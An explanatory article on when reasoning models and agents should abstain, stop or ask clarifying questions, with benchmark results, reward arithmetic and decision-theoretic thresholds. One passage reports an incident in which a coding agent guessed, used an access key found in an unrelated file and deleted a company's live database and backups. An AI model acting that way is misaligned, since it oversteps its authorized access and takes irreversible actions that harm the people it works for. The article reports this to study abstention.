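# Abstention and asking for help in reasoning models and agents

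## What it means for a reasoning model or an agent to stop, decline or ask

In research on language models, abstention means withholding a definite answer. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", stating which fact is missing, or replying with a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 test sets from researchers at Meta, also counts an answer that settles one part of a question and leaves the rest open. Refusing a harmful request is different, because the model could answer but its developer has decided that it should not.

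Abstention is a practical problem for reasoning models, which work through a question at length before they answer, and for agents, which act on a computer or some other system on a person's behalf. Both reach points where they should not carry on.

### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer, before the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's open reasoning models, uses a template that only specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, with no limits on the content of the reasoning. The answer depends on the chain, so an assumption made in the chain can carry over into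 the answer.

The training method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for a final result that can be checked, regardless of the steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. A program compared its answers to maths problems with the known answers, or ran its code against test cases. A second reward covered only the use of the tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length.

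DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts at the same problem. With $G$ attempts (16 in DeepSeek's case) and a reward $r_i$ for attempt $i$, the score, or advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct and that, ignoring the tags, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" also earns 0, so it has the same advantage as a confident error. If all 16 attempts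 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem about whether to guess or decline.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy-only rewards as typical. Such a reward gives a lucky guess full marks and an honest abstention none. How much this has changed real models is an empirical question, but *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) cites earlier work in which intensive training for reasoning weakened abstention.

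### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a cycle in which the model writes a message to a tool, the tool runs, and its output is added to the conversation. The model runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until it writes a message marked as the end of its turn.

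The software that keeps this cycle going is the harness. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word narrowly, for "the loop that calls Claude and routes Claude's tool calls". In the wider sense, a harness is all the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. An agent can therefore stop either because the model ends its turn or because the harness prevents what the model has written from running. Only the first depends on the model's judgement. Escalation means that an agent hands a decision to a person in the middle of a task, by asking, reporting a problem or requesting approval.

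### Four situations

Suppose a vet has prescribed prednisone for a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, and the owner asks a model how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The arithmetic in this example, from Kirichenko and colleagues, is simple. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 40 kg dog would get 200 mg. The model cannot work out which dose is right by reasoning longer, because the question is unanswerable, meaning that nobody could answer it from the information given. The right response is to say what is missing. Here, a good reply would explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram and ask what the dog weighs.

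A bare "I don't know" avoids a wrong answer but doesn't help the user proceed. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes some questions that reviewers had rejected as inconsistent or incomplete. The correct response to these is a "diagnostic refusal", which indicates that the problem has no well-defined answer as written and ideally explains why in brief. A refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as incorrect. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models are likewise asked in the maths prompt to give a reason after any "I don't know".

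Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues also include questions built on a false premise, questions whose answer has changed since the model's training, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. Unlike with the question about the dog's dose, further details from the user would not help with this last group, so a model that asks for them is wasting the user's time.

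A task is beyond a model's ability when it has a solution that the model cannot reliably find. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes twelve tests fail, and after long effort the agent has fixed nine and has no working idea for the other three. It should report the failure and hand over the partial work, listing the three failing tests and describing the repairs it tried. OpenAI similarly asks models to be explicit about an instruction they cannot fulfil and then attempt the rest. Models often don't do this. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reported that on a controlled set of reasoning tasks, at one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an error rate above 65% and hardly ever refused. A prompt that encouraged models to acknowledge ignorance made little difference. The test was designed to exceed the models' abilities, and a small model's results on it are weak evidence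 about the strongest current systems.

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the right result depends on. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An agent can carry out such an instruction and report success without ever learning what the user meant. A clarifying question, which asks the user for the missing or ambiguous information, can prevent this. But not every gap warrants a question, and OpenAI, in explaining its approach to these rules, expects agents to fill in some details themselves while keeping side effects under control. In one of its examples, a user wants a complete business trip to London booked. The assistant assumes non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000, sets out the whole plan and asks once whether to go ahead.

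In the fourth situation, the agent has the knowledge and skill to take an action, and may be right that it would help, but nobody has authorized it. For example, a user who is having trouble with a colleague may want advice on what to write, but an assistant with access to the user's messages must not contact the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI gives a nearly identical example. The agent should explain what it proposes to do and ask for approval. This rule is strict, since it applies even when a step outside the agreed scope seems to be in the user's interest, but an exception would let the agent decide for itself when the limits apply.

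### Why the situations are easy to confuse

A model that says "I can't solve this" is describing its own ability, while "this can't be solved" is a claim about the problem. In the game of 24, for example, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Four ones can make at most 4, so that puzzle has no solution, and anyone can verify this by going through the combinations. If a model fails sixteen times on another set of numbers, the failures are evidence about its ability but don't prove that the puzzle is unsolvable. A user told that the model can't solve a problem may try a stronger model or a specialist, but if the problem has no solution, it is sensible to give up or change the problem.

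In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a problem is solvable from how hard it is for a given model. They argue that existing models often mistake a contradiction in a problem for difficulty and produce an answer anyway. Some of their measurements support this. On problems from recent AIME competitions, Google's Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the sound ones but detected only 21.2% of those that a language model had altered to contain a contradiction. On the game of 24, it scored 94.0% on both the solvable and unsolvable sets, so the weakness depends heavily on the kind of problem. The 21.2% figure is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only 47 problems. Still, the AIME result suggests that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at noticing when no solution exists.

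Researchers don't always distinguish problems that have no solution from problems that a particular model can't solve. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) labels a coding problem "unsolvable" if the model under test can't solve it, so the label can change from one model to another. Readers who compare detection rates across papers need to check what each paper means by "unsolvable".

Agents also introduce a confusion between being able to do something and being allowed to do it. For example, a working password shows that the system will accept an action, but it isn't evidence that the person who set the task wanted the agent to take it.

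### Two opposite errors

A system can err by continuing when it should have stopped, or by stopping or asking when it should have continued, and tests need a measure for each error. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, and it falls when the model continues instead. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted, and it falls when the model declines needlessly. Suppose 40 questions in a set of 100 call for abstention, and a model abstains 30 times, 24 of them rightly. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. A model that declined everything would have 100% recall but only 40% precision, so high recall alone doesn't show that a model abstains well. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall because precision was generally high among the models they tested. Their 2025 finding covers only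 those models, and training a model to abstain more could easily lower its precision.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it succeeds. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. An overconfident model tends to continue when it should stop, and an underconfident one tends to give up too early. But calibration concerns only the chance of success, and a model can be rightly certain that a command will work without having the authority to run it.

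Needless questions take up users' time. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could also get users into the habit of approving every request automatically. They would then approve an important request without considering it.

### What length and action add

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to invent missing information. In the dog question, the model might suppose for the sake of argument that the dog weighs 20 kg, treat that weight as given several paragraphs later, and confidently answer 100 mg. Kirichenko and colleagues saw models make up missing context in this way. They also found models that expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer.

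Reasoning models often detect that information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of the chain to identify the missing information, but then kept writing. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave models maths problems with a premise removed. In roughly 20% of the failures, the model recognized in its chain that it needed to ask but did not. More reasoning is unlikely to help in those cases, because the chain already contains the observation that should have ended it.

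An agent can act on a premise it has invented. Even a small risk per step adds up. If an agent had a 1% chance at each step of acting on a false assumption, and the steps were independent, it would do so at least once in about 40% of 50-step tasks. Real steps are not independent, and one false assumption tends to lead to others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets long-running models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after failures that its existing tests had not captured.

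An incident in April 2026 combined several of these mistakes. PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for rental businesses, was using a coding agent in its staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent encountered a credential mismatch and did not ask him about it. Instead, it used an access key it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

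TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's later statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not read the hosting company's documentation. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the action, but this one is consistent with the sequence of events, in which the agent lacked a fact, guessed, and used a key that nobody had given it for this purpose. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more weight on the systems around the model. The key had broad permissions, and the hosting company's interface let a single call erase the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation.

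## Working out whether to answer, stop or ask

An unsure model has up to four options: answer (or act), decline, ask, or keep reasoning. Decision theory compares options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The inputs are usually rough estimates, but the calculation shows which of them matter.

### The answering threshold

Suppose that a model can only answer or decline. A right answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected value of answering is

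$$q - c(1-q) = (1+c)q - c$$

This is above 0 only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 9 times as many, the threshold is 90%. If wrong answers lose no points, as under accuracy-only rewards, any guess is worth making.

The formula can also be solved for the penalty, so someone who wants a threshold of $t$ can set the penalty for an error at $t/(1-t)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating both numbers in a test's instructions, so that a model can use them to work out whether a guess is worth the risk. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

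The threshold applies to each question separately, so a model can meet it on average and still answer questions it should have skipped. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a model is certain of 80 answers and has an even chance of being right on 20 others. If it answers everything, about 90% of its answers will be right. But each doubtful answer has an expected value of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the 20 doubtful answers cancel out everything the model gained on the other 80.

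Models can follow a stated threshold to some extent. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the threshold written into each prompt. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes were in the right direction, but a model that applied the 90% threshold perfectly would have been right at least 90% of the time.

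Declining is often worth more than 0, because a person or a stronger model can take over. If this fallback is worth $a$, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ and a fallback worth 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

### Adding a question

Now suppose a user tells an agent to send a contract to Alex, and the address book has two people of that name. The agent is 70% confident that the user means the first. Sending the contract to the right person is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one costs 20, and a question costs the user 2 in time and attention. Acting is worth

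$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

If the user's reply settles the matter, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. An agent that considered only acting or declining would send the contract, since sending is worth 1 and declining is worth 0, and would miss the much better option of asking.

At confidence $p$, acting is worth $10p - 20(1-p)$, or $30p - 20$. This exceeds 8 only when $p$ is above 28/30, or about 93%. If the contract is confidential and a mistake loses 200, acting is worth $210p - 200$, and the break-even point is 208/210, or about 99%.

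| Confidence | Acting, if a mistake costs 20 | Acting, if a mistake costs 200 | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | −95 | 8 |
| 70% | 1 | −53 | 8 |
| 90% | 7 | −11 | 8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | −0.5 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 99.5% | 9.85 | 8.95 | 8 |

In general, if success is worth $G$, a mistake is worth $-L$ and asking a question subtracts $k$, asking is better than acting when $(1-p)(G+L) > k$, where $1-p$ is the chance of a mistake and $G+L$ is the difference in value between success and failure.

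### When the reply may not settle the matter

Users sometimes give vague replies. Let $r$ be the probability that the reply identifies the right Alex, and suppose that otherwise the agent is still 70% confident and sends the contract anyway. In the original example, asking is then worth $10r + (1-r) - 2$, or $9r - 1$, which is better than acting at once if $r$ is above about 22%. But an unreliable reply lowers the confidence above which the agent should act without asking. This threshold falls from about 93% for a fully reliable reply to about 87% when $r$ is 50%.

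A reply can also mislead the agent, for instance because the user misread the question. If acting on the reply succeeds 90% of the time, asking is worth 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 when the loss from a mistake is 20, and 9 − 20 − 2 = −13 when the loss is 200. In the second case, the agent should confirm the recipient some other way or leave the contract unsent.

In longer tasks, an agent may get the answer to its question too late to use it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. On one benchmark, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the expected actions succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of the tasks, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. The success rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal at the 30% point, and to 39%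 at the 70% point, where learning it no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more gradually. The samples were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline in the answer's value to the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. They argue that if half the actions depended on it, the answer can have at most half its original value, because the agent cannot undo those actions.

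### A procedure for several readings and questions

Real requests often have more than two readings, and an agent can choose among several questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the quantities and then apply the following steps:

1. List the plausible readings of the request and estimate the probability of each.
2. Find the action with the highest expected value at present.
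3. For each candidate question, predict the possible replies and their probabilities. Find the best action after each reply and average the values of those actions.
4. From this average, subtract the value found in step 2 and the cost of the question.
5. Ask the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and repeat the steps with the reply. Otherwise take the best action, which may be to decline.

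In the contract example, the difference between asking and acting is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. A question is worth nothing if every reply would lead to the same action. If both people called Alex read the same shared mailbox, the agent doesn't need to know which one the user meant.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the procedure with one that values clarifying questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the first reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with about 5.6 clarifying questions per conversation. The second scored nearly as well, at most 0.54, but asked up to nine, so the first method's benefit was mostly that users had fewer questions to answer.

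A fixed confidence threshold for asking has a similar weakness, because it ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave an agent two guessing tasks with the same penalty for each question asked. A correct guess earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a medical diagnosis. Their method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed threshold had stopped. The best threshold also depended on the penalty. In one set of tests, it was 90% when the penalty was small and 50% when it was ten times as large.

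Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. Suppose the agent only drafts the message to Alex, and the user will notice and fix a wrong recipient, which lowers the value of the result from 10 to 7. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, which is more than the 8 from asking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the number of questions it had needed before. The other methods they tested needed more. Acting first is better only if the user can undo the action, so this does not apply to a contract that has already been sent.

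### Continued reasoning as a stopping problem

Each further step of reasoning takes computing time and delays the reply, but it may produce a solution. If the question is unanswerable, that chance is zero and the model should stop at once. Whether to continue on a hard but solvable problem depends on whether the chance of solving it justifies the extra computing time and delay.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) compares repeated attempts by a language model to the Pandora's Box problem, for which the economist Martin Weitzman found the best strategy in the 1970s. A person faces closed boxes with uncertain prizes, pays to open each one and can keep only the best prize. His strategy is to keep opening boxes while the expected improvement on the best prize so far exceeds the cost of opening another. Suppose each attempt by a model costs $1 and has a 30%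 chance of yielding an answer worth $10. The model should stop once its best answer is worth about $6.70, because another attempt would then add an average of 0.3 × ($10 − $6.70), or about $1. It should therefore return a partial solution worth $7 but try again if its best is worth only $5.

This assumes that the model's chances of success are known. In practice, each failure gives evidence about them. Suppose a task is equally likely to be within a model's ability or beyond it. If it is within the model's ability, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. As before, a solution is worth 10 and each attempt subtracts 1, but the model has nothing to hand over if it fails. The first attempt has a 15% chance of success, so its expected value is 1.5, which justifies trying. After one failure the chance is about 12%, which still justifies another attempt. After two failures it is just under 10%,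 so another attempt would be worth less than 1 and the model should stop, even though the task may still be within its ability.

*OS-Pruner* (2026) applies this idea within a single chain of thought. It trains a separate policy to let the chain continue only when the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for the extra tokens. The best stopping point therefore depends heavily on the size of that penalty. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best stopping point under one penalty was about 6,000 tokens, which saved about half the computing but lowered accuracy by about 6%. Doubling the penalty moved the stopping point to about 2,000 tokens.

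*Knowing When to Quit*, by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, sets out a simpler rule for abstaining partway through an answer. A correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and abstaining has a fixed value in between, which represents the benefit of passing the problem to a human expert or a stronger model. At every token, the method estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far, and stops generating if this falls below the value of abstaining. If abstaining is worth 0.4, for example, the model stops once its estimated chance of success falls below 40%.

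The estimate comes from a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. Davidov and colleagues trained it on completed solutions, labelling every point in a solution by whether the final answer was correct. They used the final answer because the model may later lose a correct intermediate result or fix a wrong one.

Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule does at least as well as never abstaining, but the proof assumes that the probability of success is known exactly. Even then, the rule can stop too early. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.4 and the current chance of success is 35%, so the rule stops. Suppose also that the next stretch of reasoning would show the chance to be either 70% or 0, with equal probability. Continuing, then taking the fallback only if the chance turns out to be 0, has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The model should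 therefore continue unless the penalty for the extra tokens is more than 0.15. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting". Their proof that the rule is the best possible also requires an underlying model that no other model could beat.

In the experiments, the small model Phi-3-mini solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the method abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before generation or at a fixed point during it. Out of 100 problems, the user would therefore get about 6 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 correct and 84 wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on who handles the unanswered problems.

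Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to ask the user for a missing fact. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and that its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently.

### KnowNo and its guarantee

An earlier method avoids putting values on outcomes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help often enough to reach a success rate chosen by the user, such as 85%. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

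A language model first proposes four actions, and the planner adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. The scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets the cut-off for keeping an option by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers.

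Ren and colleagues used 400 such cases. For each one, they subtracted the score of the correct action from 1, so a high result means the model gave the correct action a low score. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts these results from lowest to highest and takes the 341st. If that result is 0.92, the planner keeps every action in a new situation that scores at least 0.08 (1 − 0.92). If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If only one action remains, the robot goes ahead without asking.

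A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the correct action misses the cut-off in at most about 15% of new cases. Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of calibration cases. They also extended the method to multi-step tasks by scoring each sequence by its weakest step.

The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is unreliable, but the model then has to ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

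The guarantee has four main assumptions:

- New situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so it may not hold after a robot moves to a different kitchen.
- The person who helps always picks the right action.
- The text given to the model describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out the action it has chosen.

The last assumption failed in the kitchen tests with a real robot. The plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average that counts all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a drink in the wrong bin. Someone who needs more protection from failures like the first has to calibrate dangerous tasks separately, with a stricter target.

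### Where the rule fails in practice

Models' probabilities are often wrong, and these errors do more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose the agent with the confidential contract believes it is 99.5% likely to have the right Alex, but agents that confident are right only 95% of the time. It sends the contract, expecting a value of almost 9, but the true expected value is −0.5, and asking would have been worth 8. Such overconfidence is hard to detect by testing. Even 300 test cases without a mistake would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more.

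Rough estimates are enough when the options are far apart in expected value. If the penalty is 200 for a mistake and 2 for a question, the agent should ask a question at either 50% or 98% confidence. Close to the break-even point, errors in the estimates can lead the agent to ask too much or too little. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty for a question to 0.20, their method lost 0.96 points on average in one test, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

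The calculation also requires the agent to notice that it has a decision to make. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database assumed that its action would affect only the test environment. An agent that never considers the correct interpretation gives it a probability of zero, so asking about it will not seem worthwhile.

How bad a mistake or an interruption would be depends on the user, and an agent can't work that out from its own confidence. If the agent is 70% confident and the penalty for a mistake is 20, it should ask only if the penalty for interrupting the user is less than 9. A user at a desk may hardly notice a question, while one in the middle of a meeting may prefer to risk a mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set limits on how many words they want to read and write, and messages within those limits carry no penalty. The limits account for some of the user's effort,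 but a ten-word question can still interrupt their work. A mistake may also harm other people, such as the client whose contract goes to a stranger.

Each question can burden the user more than the last, but Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost, which they describe as a simplification. If the first question costs 2, the second 4 and so on, five questions cost 30 instead of 10, more than the contract is worth. Users who have begun to approve requests out of habit also give less reliable replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it can't plan for either effect. KnowNo assigns no cost to interruptions, and in a task with several steps and a target success rate of 75%, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. An agent can reduce the burden by collecting its questions into one message, if it finds them before it has done much of the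 work.

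## Testing whether training for reasoning has reduced abstention

Training for reasoning makes a model better at reaching answers, but it may also make the model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Testing this requires comparing the model with its version from before that training. A reasoning model's mistakes on unanswerable questions aren't enough evidence, because ordinary models make the same mistakes.

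### Setting up the comparison

The right comparison for a reasoning model is the model its developers started from. A comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, for instance, would also reflect differences in size, data and earlier training.

The questions should also come in pairs, with each answerable question next to a copy that lacks something the answer depends on. Topic and difficulty then stay almost the same, so a model can't score well by declining whatever looks hard. Kirichenko and colleagues made such copies from three standard maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. One altered question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. It gives four options but neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. Deletion is quick but can leave an obvious gap. Editing a single condition makes the gap harder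 to see, but someone then has to check that the new problem has no answer.

A report of this test should give abstention recall, false abstentions (the share of answerable questions that the model declines) and accuracy on the answerable questions. For example, a model might abstain on 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of their 100 answerable partners before training, and on 50 and 5 afterwards. Its recall would fall by 20 points, but its precision would rise from 78% (70/90) to 91% (50/55). The model would answer more questions of both kinds, and a user who dislikes needless refusals might prefer it. If it still declined 20 of the answerable questions, the same fall in recall would mean it had become worse at telling the two kinds apart. Accuracy shows whether the training improved the model's reasoning.

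The number of questions limits how small a change the test can detect. With 100 unanswerable questions and recall near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each model's recall and about 7 points for the difference between two models. A fall of 20 points would be easy to detect. Detecting a fall of 2 points takes roughly 5,000 questions per model, or somewhat fewer if both models get the same questions.

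Both models should also get the same instructions. Explicitly permitting "I don't know" in the prompt changes what the test measures, so it is worth running the test with and without that permission.

### A paired comparison on 20 datasets

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and kept those in which abstention was the right response to at least some questions. Including their three altered tests, the benchmark had 20 datasets and over 35,000 questions. They tested 20 models on it, most of them without training for reasoning. Depending on the dataset, recall ranged from almost perfect, on one set of questions with unknowable answers, to close to zero, on medical questions from which the researchers had removed every detail about the patient. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70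 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Because abstention takes many forms, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply counted as abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of replies, and two larger judges did no better than 89%. The 88% comes from about 150 replies, all written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on replies from reasoning models is untested. The judge also missed 17% of the real abstentions. Its prompt included the label that marked whether the question called for abstention, which may have biased its judgments in close cases. Errors like these could obscure a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models, but they are unlikely to create one of 20 points unless the judge misclassifies replies from reasoning models far more often than replies from other models.

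The collection allows two paired comparisons. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with added training for reasoning, and s1.1 32B is the same for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. These are their averages across the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
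| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

The falls of 20 and 28 points average 24, which matches the 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues give as their main result, so that figure is in percentage points. The models lost 30% and 39% of their initial recall.

Both models did become more accurate, so the training had worked. But the original models rarely declined needlessly, so the reasoning models had few false abstentions to eliminate to offset the drop in recall. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell as well. Recall also fell on maths, where reasoning models should do best. Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97% of the answerable questions correctly on two sets of maths word problems. The DeepSeek version was slightly less accurate on those sets and abstained much less.

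The limit of 4,000 tokens on each reasoning model's chain of thought could have exaggerated the falls in abstention. When a model reached the limit, the software forced it to answer, and for s1.1 it also inserted the words "Final Answer:". On the ladder question, s1.1 identified the length as missing, tried one length after another without success, and then gave one of the four options as its final answer. A model prompted for its final answer in the middle of a calculation is probably less likely to reply that the question has no answer. A fairer test would let the chain finish, or at least report the interrupted cases separately.

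### Varying the length of the reasoning

To test whether the amount of reasoning mattered, Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Higher limits improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall didn't improve on one set of maths word problems and got worse on another (UMWP). The DeepSeek model behaved similarly on the altered science questions and the harder maths. On the simpler word problems, it often finished within 512 tokens, so the limits hardly affected it.

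Recall on UMWP was higher at the short token limits, which suggests that interrupting the model to force an answer was not the main cause of the missing abstentions there. If it were, recall should have been lowest at the short limits, because a limit of 512 tokens interrupts more reasoning chains than a limit of 4,096. Forcing an answer may still have lowered recall at every length.

OpenAI's o1 did not show the same trend. On the altered science questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two maths sets with published figures, recall changed by no more than 3 percentage points between settings. OpenAI does not disclose what the effort setting does, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it corresponds to a token limit.

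Across all the datasets, o1 had a recall of 66%, against 69% for GPT-4o. This shows that a model can be trained to reason and still abstain about as often as ordinary models of its time, though the comparison isn't paired.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, recovered some of the lost abstentions. In theirs, Kirichenko and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to question false assumptions and to ask for clarification when a request was underspecified. On multiple-choice questions, the model was to pick an option only if there was enough information. Recall rose for both reasoning and ordinary models, with no large loss of precision. The researchers doubt that a prompt can repair a model's underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. But a prompt can't supply an ability that the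 model lacks, so if a few sentences of instruction bring abstentions back, at least some of the loss must come from the model's default behavior.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards could reduce abstention

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Although GRPO scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, it makes answering more common overall, because only answers can be right. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, 8 are wrong and 4 end in "I don't know", the 12 attempts that give an answer have an average advantage of about +0.19, compared with −0.58 for the abstentions. Adding unanswerable problems wouldn't correct this unless abstaining on them were rewarded.

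Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to the summary by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, they argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention, which reinforces overconfidence during the later stages of training. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 4 right and scores 64. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will pick the second, even though it gives 36 wrong answers and the first gives none. Choosing models this way can therefore favor guessing, whatever the reward was during training.

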